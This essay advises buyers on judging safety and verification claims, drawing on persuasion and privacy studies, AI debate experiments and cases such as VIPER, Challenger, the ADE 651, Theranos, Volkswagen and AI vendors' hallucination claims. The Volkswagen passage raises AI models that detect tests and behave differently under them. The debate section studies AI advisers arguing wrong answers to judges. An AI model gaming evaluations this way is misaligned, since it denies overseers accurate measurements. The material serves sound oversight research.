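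Levy concludes that people mostly use these criteria to extend trust they already have, so the criteria fail when someone doesn't already know whom to trust. His main examples are public disputes about climate change and COVID-19, in which some participants work hard to look like experts. He is probably right about a citizen choosing between two strangers on television. But a buyer can choose the reviewers, set their terms and require the vendor to hand over files, which makes several of the criteria much more useful.

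### An equation that meant nothing

Mathematics can impress people who can't follow it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the research described in two short abstracts on a scale from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders who fish and hunt turtles, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. For each participant, one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, had an extra sentence at the end. This sentence presented an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

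On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points above the other one. The difference depended on what they had studied.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

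The figures for mathematics and medicine are small enough to be due to chance. Experience of reading research didn't protect people, since the equation impressed readers of over 100 reports at least as much as readers of 10 to 100. Eriksson cautions that something other than mathematical training may explain the difference between fields. He also cites a 2008 experiment in which Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience added, but neuroscientists did not.

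Participants in both experiments judged the quality of research or explanations, and those in Eriksson's did not have to spend money. The effect was modest relative to the variation in individual ratings, but in a tender scored out of 100, five points could decide between two close bids. A panel could ask members who can't follow the formulas to score a version of the bid without them, and ask a reviewer what each formula adds to the claim. Eriksson did not test this remedy, but it takes little effort.

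### What people think a privacy guarantee covers

The US Census Bureau, Apple and Google already offer the public a formal guarantee called differential privacy. A computer adds random noise to data or to published results, so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Including one person's data can multiply the probability of any given set of results by at most e^ε.

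Suppose an employer surveys its staff, and there is a 1% chance that the published result would make a particular employee look like a critic even if she did not take part. Taking part could raise that chance to at most 1.65% if the system's ε is 0.5, and to at most about 55% if ε is 4. A brochure could truthfully describe both systems as "differentially private".

The guarantee also depends on where the noise is added. In the *local* model, each person's device adds noise before sending any data. In the *central* model, the organization collects the true data and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker who breaks in can read everything it collected.

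Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, the press and academic papers. They found that most did not say which model of differential privacy applied, and condensed them into six typical descriptions. Their two surveys had 2,424 respondents in all. In one, 1,208 people imagined being asked for their salary or medical records. Most of them read one of the six descriptions, while a control group read none. Everyone then answered questions about who could still see their information.

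Each description raised respondents' expectations of at least one kind of protection, but the kind varied haphazardly. A description that called the method the "gold standard" nearly doubled the odds that a respondent expected protection from hackers, an expectation that is wrong under the central model. Respondents were right about roughly half of the possible leaks if the system used the central model, and fewer than half if it used the local one. None of the six descriptions significantly changed respondents' willingness to share their data.

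In *Models Matter* (2024), Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested a privacy label. The label lists five groups, such as hackers, employees and police with a court order, and states whether each might still see the data. Among 698 respondents, those who saw a label answered about one more question out of five correctly than those who read the best earlier text. Explaining how the noise works, or comparing it to a disguise, brought no significant improvement.

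People were also poor judges of their own understanding. One explanation, which combined the mechanism with the comparison, made respondents feel that they understood better but didn't improve their answers. Across the survey, the correlation between how well people felt they understood and how well they actually did was only 0.085, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Asking colleagues whether a vendor's summary is clear will therefore reveal little, so it is better to ask them a question with a right answer, such as "Could the tool exceed the limit if a nurse forgets to enter a dose?"

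Smart and colleagues admit that their label gave people the answers to the test. That is a fair criticism of the score, but a buyer wants exactly those answers. They also found that labels worked best for trust when they came with a short account of the mechanism, and they warn that labels can be wrong, as some in Apple's app store have been. An independent reviewer should therefore check each line. For the dosing tool, a label might look like this:

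| What could go wrong | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The tool proposes more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours, and the record is complete. | Yes |
| It does so because a nurse forgot to enter a dose. | No |
| It proposes a safe dose for the wrong patient. | No |
| It exceeds the limit after an update. | No, unless the vendor has proved the new version |

Labels of this kind suit formal guarantees, but a statistical guarantee also needs a number. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, asked 963 people to imagine wanting to criticize their manager in a staff survey. One group read how many of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe they had been critical, both if they took part and if they did not. A second group saw the same odds with a picture of 100 small icons, and a third saw ten sample reports instead. A comparison group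 read a simple description of a survey with no added noise.

Respondents who saw the chances illustrated with icons had 2.4 times the odds of a higher score on two questions about the risk. For those who saw sample reports, the odds of a higher score fell to about a third. Explaining the chances in words alone worked much better than showing sample reports. People who learned how strong the protection was also became less willing to share their data as the protection got weaker, which suggests that the number influenced their decision.

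A sales demonstration usually consists of a few sample outputs, so buyers can't tell how often the product fails. A vendor can instead write, "Of 10,000 proposed doses, as many as 3 may be wrong," and put the figure for the hospital's current practice beside it. Both figures should be out of 10,000. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite research showing that people may think 1 in 10 is a smaller risk than 10 in 100 because the numbers are smaller.

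Even specialists need the conditions spelled out. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a data release with a confusing statement of what the guarantee protected. Researchers in the field thought the guarantee was weaker than it was, and the original authors had to correct them. The 12 experts interviewed for the paper largely agreed on what an organization should disclose, including ε and the unit of data that the guarantee covers. They agreed much less on which values are normal, so a buyer who has the right number may still need help judging it.

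### Hearing both sides

The label and the odds help people understand a claim, but they don't help them decide whether it is true. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one way to do that, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from early experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates about a reading passage failed to help judges. In later experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and debate worked better than a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges in this setup, and that making the debaters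 more persuasive increased the benefit. But Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no private text, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and had them judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two AI systems argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

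Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 participants, using less familiar subjects such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant judged only one exchange, in which each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject.

| Experiment | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
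|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

The single-adviser column matters most to buyers because a vendor's presentation usually takes that form. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judges were still right afterwards. When judges began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. Many judges could not tell whether the adviser was right.

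Debate helped judges only a little. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who had heard a debate chose correctly between two answers 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the COVID-19 experiment, the sceptical judges did 4.7 points better with debate than with a single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also tested judges on a related question that the debaters had not discussed. They say the benefit carried over, but the rise in accuracy from 51% to 58% was not statistically significant. A buyer who has heard a good argument about one safety property should not assume it has improved their judgement of the others.

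Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised the accuracy of human judges from 46% to 65%. Discussion carried a risk, however. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. An evaluation panel could therefore record each member's verdict before anyone speaks.

Leaving the judging to an AI system is not yet safe. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate, better than the human judges. In the newer experiment, however, debate raised one model's accuracy from 85% to 90% and may have lowered another's from 85% to 79%.

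These results support paying someone to argue against the vendor, with some conditions. Both debaters in the experiments were copies of the same AI model, so they were equally capable. But a vendor knows far more about its product than an outsider does, so the opponent will need the proof files, the test records and enough skill to use them. The vendor must also be able to reply, since a critic who goes unanswered is in the same position as a single adviser and could lead the buyer to reject a good product. A written exchange of three short turns each, with questions from the buyer in between, would be close to the format tested.

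### An experiment worth running

None of these experiments asked regulators or buyers to judge a safety proof for an AI system. Most of the participants were members of the public who spent minutes on the task for a small payment and had nothing to lose by being wrong. A procurement officer has weeks, colleagues and a legal duty to choose carefully, but also faces a deadline and pressure from salespeople. It is hard to predict in which direction these differences would change the results. Dibia and colleagues write that even for differential privacy, researchers still need to study how to explain guarantees to legal and regulatory staff.

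The SP1 announcement would suit such a study because its faults are now public. Researchers could give one group of procurement officers the original announcement, a second group a list of what could still go wrong, and a third group a critic's objections with the vendor's reply. They could then count how many in each group asked about the 11 instructions that lacked a sound proof.

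## Cases of fraud and overclaiming, and how each came to light

A procurement officer who believed the SP1 announcement in an experiment would lose nothing, but the buyers and officials in the cases below relied on claims to make real decisions, and in some cases people lost money or their lives. Three of the cases ended in criminal convictions. In the others, sellers overstated what they had, or managers seem to have believed a figure that nobody had properly worked out.

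### A microprocessor sold as proved correct

In the 1980s, three researchers at a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, England, designed VIPER, a simple microprocessor for systems in which a fault could kill someone. The sociologist MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines* how it reached the market. In 1986 a government advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually become compulsory for any system whose failure could cause more than ten deaths. VIPER seemed to be the only chip on sale that could meet such a rule. Its designers wrote that they had used formal methods to prove the detailed circuit design matched the specification. A 1988 advertisement went further and promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to the specification.

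Customers saw these statements and enthusiastic coverage in the technical press. In 1988, Charter Technologies, a small English firm, signed a contract with the ministry to sell VIPER's software tools.

NASA paid two specialists at an American verification company, Brock and Hunt, to examine the claim. Their *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) found that most of the proof was missing. The proof was meant to link four descriptions of the chip, each more detailed than the one before. The first stated what each instruction should do, the second set out the steps in carrying out an instruction, the third described the chip's main components, and the fourth listed its individual logic gates.

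| Link | What the researchers had done |
|---|---|
| Instructions to steps | Avra Cohn at Cambridge completed a machine-checked proof of more than a million inferences, but the later argument bypassed this link. |
| Instructions to components | Cohn stopped with the proof unfinished, after more than 7 million inferences. |
| Components to gates | The designers ran over 6,000 test patterns, but nobody proved that these covered every case. |
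| Gates to physical chip | No proof is possible here, so the designers had separate manufacturers make the chip. |

VIPER's top-level specification also had gaps. It didn't mention one of the chip's main safety features, which was to stop if its memory failed to respond in time, and it didn't define what the addition instruction meant for negative numbers. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", though its designers had simulated and checked it extensively.

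A customer could have discovered much of this by asking for the status of each link. According to MacKenzie, the designers' main paper made clear that part of the proof was still under construction. *VIPER project*, a summary archived by NASA, describes "a partial proof of correctness". Cohn warned in 1989 that people should take great care in describing her part of the work as verification. These qualifications seem to have been lost between the research papers and the advertisements. Brock and Hunt list Digby Dyke, Charter's managing director, as the author of the 1988 advertisement, so the firm had helped to spread the claim it later complained had misled it.

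The designers took the criticism well. MacKenzie reports that their former leader, John Cullyer, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft. John Kershaw, who led the project when the review came out, wrote in its foreword that careful informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips made him confident in the design, but he accepted that nobody could strictly claim a "proof" of a physical device. The ministry was less forthcoming. According to Hansard (1991), it told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about the word "proved", that nobody had found an error in the design, and that no other commercial microprocessor had been as rigorously documented and tested. It also said that none of its own safety-critical systems used VIPER. Three years earlier, a minister had expected the chip to go into critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

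Charter sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The firm went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof. VIPER had sold badly partly because it was slow and customers preferred chips they knew. Some people thought Brock and Hunt's standard was too strict, because most published mathematics would fail it. Their employer was also developing a verified processor, which the review repeatedly presents as the better example. But anyone can confirm that a proof is unfinished, whoever points it out, and Cohn had said that her own work was unfinished.

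On this evidence, the claims about VIPER were overstated but not fraudulent. The description used in one of the proofs also contained honest mistakes that a buyer would have struggled to find. Cullyer had worked out the proof of the chain's top link by hand in three weeks. Cohn found the mistakes when she redid it by machine, which took six months. In one of them, the processor checked the previous instruction for validity instead of the one it had just fetched. The mistakes did not affect the chip itself, which was not built from that description.

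### One chance in 100,000

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compares estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. NASA's managers put the chance at about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

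In a 1985 safety analysis, NASA justified the low figure of "1 in 100,000" by reasoning that, because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA also explained that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of the numerical probabilities used for uncrewed ones. An official who asked for the calculation behind the figure would have learned that none existed.

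Feynman tested the figure in two ways that need little mathematics. He first looked at past launches. Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for public safety at launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for the early failures of new designs, which lowered the rate to perhaps 1 in 50, and thought special care might get it below 1 in 100. He thought 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. The shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

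NASA's managers replied that the records of uncrewed rockets did not apply to a vehicle built with much more care. That is a reasonable objection to the exact figure of 1 in 25, but it can't justify a failure rate several thousand times lower. Feynman also pointed out that the managers themselves relied on history when they cited the success of earlier crewed flights. There had been too few of those flights to support their estimate. By the rule of three, the 24 shuttle flights before the accident could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 8.

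His other method was to put the same question to different people. For the shuttle's main engines alone, he collected these estimates of the chance of failure:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

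Feynman later recalled a meeting at Marshall where he asked three engineers and a manager to write down their estimates of the risk separately. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that the risk could not be quantified, then said under questioning that he was 100% confident, and finally settled on 1 in 100,000. A buyer can do the same with a vendor's engineers and sales staff in an afternoon. If their failure rates differ a hundredfold, the buyer should get an explanation before signing.

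Feynman also found that NASA had gradually relaxed its definition of a failure. America's aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Some of the shuttle's engine blades cracked in tests, but NASA came to count only blades that had broken completely when it argued that the shuttle was safe to fly. By that definition, no engine had failed. NASA reasoned similarly about the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the failure of one of these seals caused the accident. Hot gas had eroded a seal on an earlier flight to a third of the depth at which seals had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as "a safety factor of three". The designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so Feynman argued that there was no safety margin, just as a bridge has none if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load.

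Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated to keep government money coming, or that they sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. NASA also had a separate group that tested the shuttle's flight software as a hostile customer would, and Feynman judged that work to be of the highest quality. The same organization produced both a baseless figure and sound software testing, so a buyer has to check the particular claim and not only the organization's reputation.

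Later analysis suggests that the engineers were too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the early risks for NASA, and found that they did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, the shuttle had only about a 7% chance of surviving its first 24 flights. NASA may have been lucky, or the new figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. Either way, the engineers underestimated the danger, so a buyer can't treat an engineer's frank answer as a measurement.

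### A bomb detector that guessed

James McCormick, a British businessman, sold a hand-held device called the ADE 651, a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna that was supposed to turn towards explosives. He claimed it had a range of up to a kilometre and drew its power from static electricity as the user walked (Sutherland, 2014, *If Karachi airport used fake bomb detectors, they should have known better*). He sold more than 7,000 units, mostly for between $2,500 and $30,000 each, according to the judge's sentencing remarks (Hone, 2013, *R v James McCormick*). Each unit cost less than $50 to make.

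Buyers saw brochures, demonstrations and scientific-sounding terms such as "electrostatic ion attraction". If they had opened the device's case, they would have found it empty. The cards that supposedly tuned the device to each explosive contained shop anti-theft tags. McCormick's first model was a relabelled novelty golf-ball finder. View from LL2's *R v McCormick*, a lawyer's account of the trial, reports that he had bought 300 of these finders, which sold in America for under $20.

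The most important thing to ask for was a double-blind test, in which nobody present, including the operator, knows where the explosive is. In a test in Mexico, scientists hid a sample in one of eight places and had an operator look for it with the GT200, a similar device from another British seller. When the operator knew the location, the device found the sample in all four attempts. When nobody present knew, it found the sample in three of 20 attempts, about what guessing would achieve. Tiny hand movements can swing the loose antenna, so even an honest salesman who knew the location could make a useless device appear to work.

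Sutherland took part in the Cambridge trials of the ADE 651, a detector based on the same principle, which the trials found to be no better than chance. Such a trial is cheap. If a sample is hidden in one of five boxes, someone who guesses has about one chance in ten million of picking the right box ten times in a row. Yvinec, writing about the Belgian Royal Military Academy's tests of mine detectors, recommends testing blind and carefully defining what the test should measure. He also describes a protocol that exposed another useless detector.

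Warnings existed before most of the sales. Corruption Tracker's *The worldwide fake bomb detector scam* lists double-blind tests of similar devices in 1998 and 2002 by Sandia, an American government laboratory. A Sandia official quoted in Skeptic's *Those Damn Magic Sticks* said the laboratory had tested several such products and none had ever done better than chance. A buyer who telephoned any national laboratory about such a device might have learned enough to reject it.

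The Intercept's *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (2015) credits a BBC investigation with prompting Britain to ban exports of the device. It also describes an employee turned whistleblower who questioned McCormick about the device. McCormick replied that it "does exactly what it's designed to. It makes money." In 2013 a jury found that McCormick had known the devices did not work, although he still insisted that they did, and Judge Hone gave him the maximum sentence of ten years. The judge accepted that nobody could tie a particular death to the device, but thought it had very probably contributed to deaths and injuries.

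This was proven fraud, but some of the buyers may have been complicit. View from LL2 quotes an American inspector general's report on Iraq, in which an Iraqi official says that 75% of the contract's value went on kickbacks to government officials. A better checklist would not have stopped people who took bribes, because they were not deceived. The soldiers at the checkpoints were deceived, but they had no say in the purchase. For the GT200, customers who were apparently not bribed, including a United Nations programme, paid as little as $5,000, while Thai agencies paid up to $48,000. An auditor doesn't need to understand a product to find a large, unexplained difference in what two public bodies paid for it.

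Members of a Thai bomb squad told American diplomats that they had never believed in the GT200, a fake bomb detector, but had orders to use it. Its defenders blamed each failure on a tired, ill or poorly trained operator, so no result could count against the device. Before any trial, the buyer and the vendor should agree in writing on what result would show that the product does not work.

### Tests that the seller controlled

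Theranos claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens agreed to offer the service in its shops. John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018) describes the negotiations. In 2010 Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter. He asked to see Theranos's laboratory, but the company refused. He then proposed a trial on 50 patients to compare Theranos's results with those of Stanford's hospital, which Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, also refused. Theranos lent Walgreens a device, but with kits for obscure tests that no other laboratory offered, so Walgreens could not compare the results with anyone else's.

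Walgreens' other evidence had all come through Theranos. It included a letter about a meeting with specialists at Johns Hopkins University, with a disclaimer that the letter was not an endorsement, and reports bearing the logos of two drug companies. Holmes later admitted in court that she had added the logos herself. According to Carreyrou, Walgreens executives went ahead partly because they feared that CVS, their main competitor, would sign a deal first.

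Former Theranos employees, among them Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, told the reporter John Carreyrou and regulators that the company's own machine was unreliable and that it ran most tests on ordinary commercial equipment. The *Wall Street Journal* published Carreyrou's first article in October 2015. Federal inspectors then found serious faults in the laboratory, and Theranos withdrew two years of results from its machine. In 2022 a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. She testified that she had believed in the technology, and that the company had hidden its use of modified commercial machines to protect a trade secret.

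Many honest companies don't show their laboratories to customers, so the secrecy was not suspicious in itself. Refusing Hunter's proposed comparison was much harder to explain, because Theranos would have revealed no secrets by receiving blood samples and returning numbers.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. Regulators had relied on a laboratory procedure that every manufacturer knew in advance, and had not routinely measured exhaust on the road. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned road tests from engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen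 oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit.

The researchers who found high emissions from Volkswagen's cars were not looking for fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions and recalled the cars for a software update. California regulators tested the updated cars, found emissions still far too high, and, with the federal environment agency, threatened to withhold approval of the next year's models. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software cheated on emissions tests, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The remedy for cars and AI models that can detect a test is to measure them in ordinary use.

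### AI products

Evolv sold walk-through scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. It said AI let the scanners detect weapons while ignoring phones and keys, so people could walk through without emptying their pockets. Many school boards saw the company's marketing and favourable summaries of outside tests. The BBC reported in 2022 that in one set of tests the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 attempts, and that the public version of the test report left this result out. Evolv argued that publishing such details would help attackers.

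In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false or unsupported claims about what its scanners could detect. Evolv settled without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred it from making such claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the inquiry had concerned its past marketing language, not whether the system worked.

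Its argument about attackers gives some reason not to publish the full test report, but it doesn't justify withholding the report from customers. A school board can sign a confidentiality agreement and read it. The board can also run its own trial with the kinds of knife it worries about. It needs both the share of weapons missed and the share of harmless bags flagged, measured at the same sensitivity setting, because a scanner that sounds an alarm for everyone misses no weapons.

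Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.) At least four large Texas hospitals had given it patient data. The Attorney General of Texas investigated, alleged that the advertised rates were probably inaccurate, and announced a settlement in September 2024. The company denied breaking the law and maintained that it had stated its rates accurately. No published finding establishes the true rate, so neither fraud nor error has been proven.

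The settlement terms are useful to any buyer. For five years, Pieces must define any such measure it advertises and explain how it is calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. The company must also tell customers about known harmful uses of the product. A definition matters because a company and a buyer may disagree about which errors are "severe". Suppose staff find 50 false statements in 100,000 summaries, and the company's reviewers classify all but one as minor. If the hospital also counts a wrong allergy or a missing diagnosis as severe, the rate could be many times higher for the same summaries.

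The meaning of "hallucination-free" was just as flexible. LexisNexis advertised its AI legal research tool as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested that tool and two from its competitor Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. By this definition, each tool hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of cases, less often than general-purpose GPT-4.

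LexisNexis replied that its promise covered only the links, meaning that each would lead to a real document. That fits the slogan's literal wording, but the tool can still mislead a lawyer by linking to a real judgment that says the opposite of what the tool claimed. Thomson Reuters at first refused the researchers access to its main product. After they published results for a different one, the company objected that they had tested the wrong tool and gave them access to the main product, which was wrong more often than LexisNexis's. Thomson Reuters said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers really ask. The researchers had deliberately included difficult questions, some resting on false premises, so both figures may be right. The products have changed since 2024, so these numbers are not a sound basis for judging the current versions.

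The Federal Trade Commission brought two similar cases, and both companies settled. In 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy, barely better than a coin toss. Workado had built the detector from academic writing but sold it for use on all kinds of text. In 2024 the commission accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. It also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised.

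### Why the difference between fraud and overstatement matters to a buyer

People who exaggerate will often answer a precise question truthfully. The VIPER team readily told Brock and Hunt which parts of the proof were unfinished, and the engineers Feynman asked wrote down an estimate that embarrassed their employer. In such cases a buyer only needs to ask, preferably by writing to the people who did the work.

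McCormick and Volkswagen would have given false answers, and Volkswagen did so for more than a year. Evidence that the seller cannot control, such as a blind trial, a measurement on the road, or a proof check on someone else's computer, works much better against deliberate deceit. The buyer seldom knows beforehand whether a seller is being deceptive. It makes sense to ask first, because asking takes almost no effort, and then to test independently the one or two answers that matter most to the decision.

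### From warning signs to further questions

Five features recur in these cases. None of them requires any technical knowledge to notice, and each also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation | Further question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller refuses access. | Theranos's laboratory, Thomson Reuters' main research tool | The seller has trade secrets or worries about security. | Will you let an independent reviewer in under a confidentiality agreement, or process samples that we supply? |
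| Nobody has defined the measure. | "Severe" hallucinations, "hallucination-free" citations, NASA's turbine-blade failures | The industry has no agreed definition. | Will you write the definition into the contract and classify these 20 examples by it? |
| The seller runs or can predict the test. | Bomb-detector demonstrations, Volkswagen's emissions tests | Independent tests cost money, and standard tests make products comparable. | May we choose the cases and keep the answers from your staff? |
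| The claim borrows prestige. | Theranos's drug-company logos, VIPER's links with a ministry and a university | The partnership is real. | Whom can we ask at that organization about what they checked? |
| The buyer is in a hurry. | Walgreens' fear of CVS, the shuttle's launch schedule | The deadline is real. | Can we start with a small trial that we can end without penalty? |

Buyers should put the question about prestige to the organization itself. Cohn at Cambridge would have told any caller that her proof was incomplete. Urgency often comes from the buyer's side rather than the seller's. Feynman found that officials had used apparently logical arguments to relax NASA's criteria so they could certify flights in time. A buyer can guard against this by writing down the conditions for approval well before the deadline and requiring a named person to sign any later change.

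### What the known cases cannot tell

This list has never been tried on honest sellers, so we don't know how well it would work as a test for dishonesty. Suppose that one vendor in 20 is deceiving its customers, that 90% of the deceivers refuse to show how their product works, and that half of the honest vendors also refuse. Among 1,000 vendors, 45 deceivers and 475 honest firms would refuse. A refusal would raise the chance of deceit only from 5% to about 9%, and a buyer who rejected every vendor that refused would turn away more than ten honest firms for each dishonest one.

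Most of the evidence comes from the follow-up question. Suppose the buyer now offers a confidentiality agreement and an independent reviewer, and 80% of the deceivers still refuse but only 5% of the honest firms do. That leaves 36 deceivers and about 24 honest firms, so a firm that refuses again has a 60% chance of being deceitful. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They show only that a sign is weak evidence when many honest firms share it, and that a good follow-up question is one an honest firm can easily say yes to.

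The absence of warning signs is also only weak reassurance. Volkswagen's cars had passed every official test, and a regulator checking for the warning signs listed here would have found little to object to except that the test procedure was predictable.

The known cases are also biased toward deceptions that are easy to detect. The bomb detectors did about as well as chance, so a few dozen trials exposed them. The Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit on ordinary drives, and the legal tools answered at least one question in six incorrectly. An outsider with a modest budget could discover these failures. False claims about very rare failures can go undetected through both a small trial and years of use, so they are probably under-represented among the known cases. They are also the kind that matters most for "provably safe" AI.

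Insiders exposed problems that outsiders could not easily test for. Theranos employees had seen quality checks fail, and NASA engineers knew about the eroded seals before the *Challenger* disaster. A buyer can't count on a whistleblower, but can ask to meet the testers without their managers present and ask each of them which result worried them most.

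## What the record of product certification teaches

Few buyers can arrange a blind trial or a private talk with the testers for every product they consider. Certification is a substitute in which an outside body examines a product once and every customer can read the result. Governments have run such schemes for security products since the 1990s, and aviation authorities have strict rules for flight software. A buyer who knows how these schemes work can often tell what a certificate covers without understanding the product.

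### How a product gets a Common Criteria certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. According to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), 17 countries have joined its recognition agreement as issuers of certificates, and 14 more accept certificates without issuing them.

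The vendor begins by writing a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should withstand, its security functions and the assumptions about its surroundings. The vendor can adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, but *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) points out that this is optional. The vendor therefore has considerable influence over what the evaluators check. The security target also defines the evaluated configuration, the exact versions, components and settings to which the result will apply.

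Next the vendor chooses a level of scrutiny and hires a laboratory. The laboratories are private companies, as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains, and a national authority must approve them. The laboratory studies the vendor's documents, repeats some of its tests and tries to break the product. A national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), supervises this work, signs the certificate and publishes a report. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

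The current text of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven evaluation assurance levels, or EALs.

| Level | Official name | Main addition | Strength of attack the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its documentation. | None stated, but the laboratory looks for publicly known flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The vendor supplies design information and its own test results. | Basic |
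| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | The tests are more complete, and the vendor controls its development sites. | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Evaluators examine part of the implementation. | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | The vendor describes the design in a restricted, precisely defined notation. | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | The vendor supplies a mathematical model of selected security rules. | High |
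| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The vendor describes the high-level design mathematically and shows that the descriptions correspond. | High |

Formal methods are therefore required only from EAL6 upward, and at EAL6 only for a model of some of the rules. Janovsky and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even the highest levels do not require a proof about the implementation, so a vendor can hold an EAL7 certificate without having proved anything about the code that runs.

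### Reading the Windows 2000 certificate

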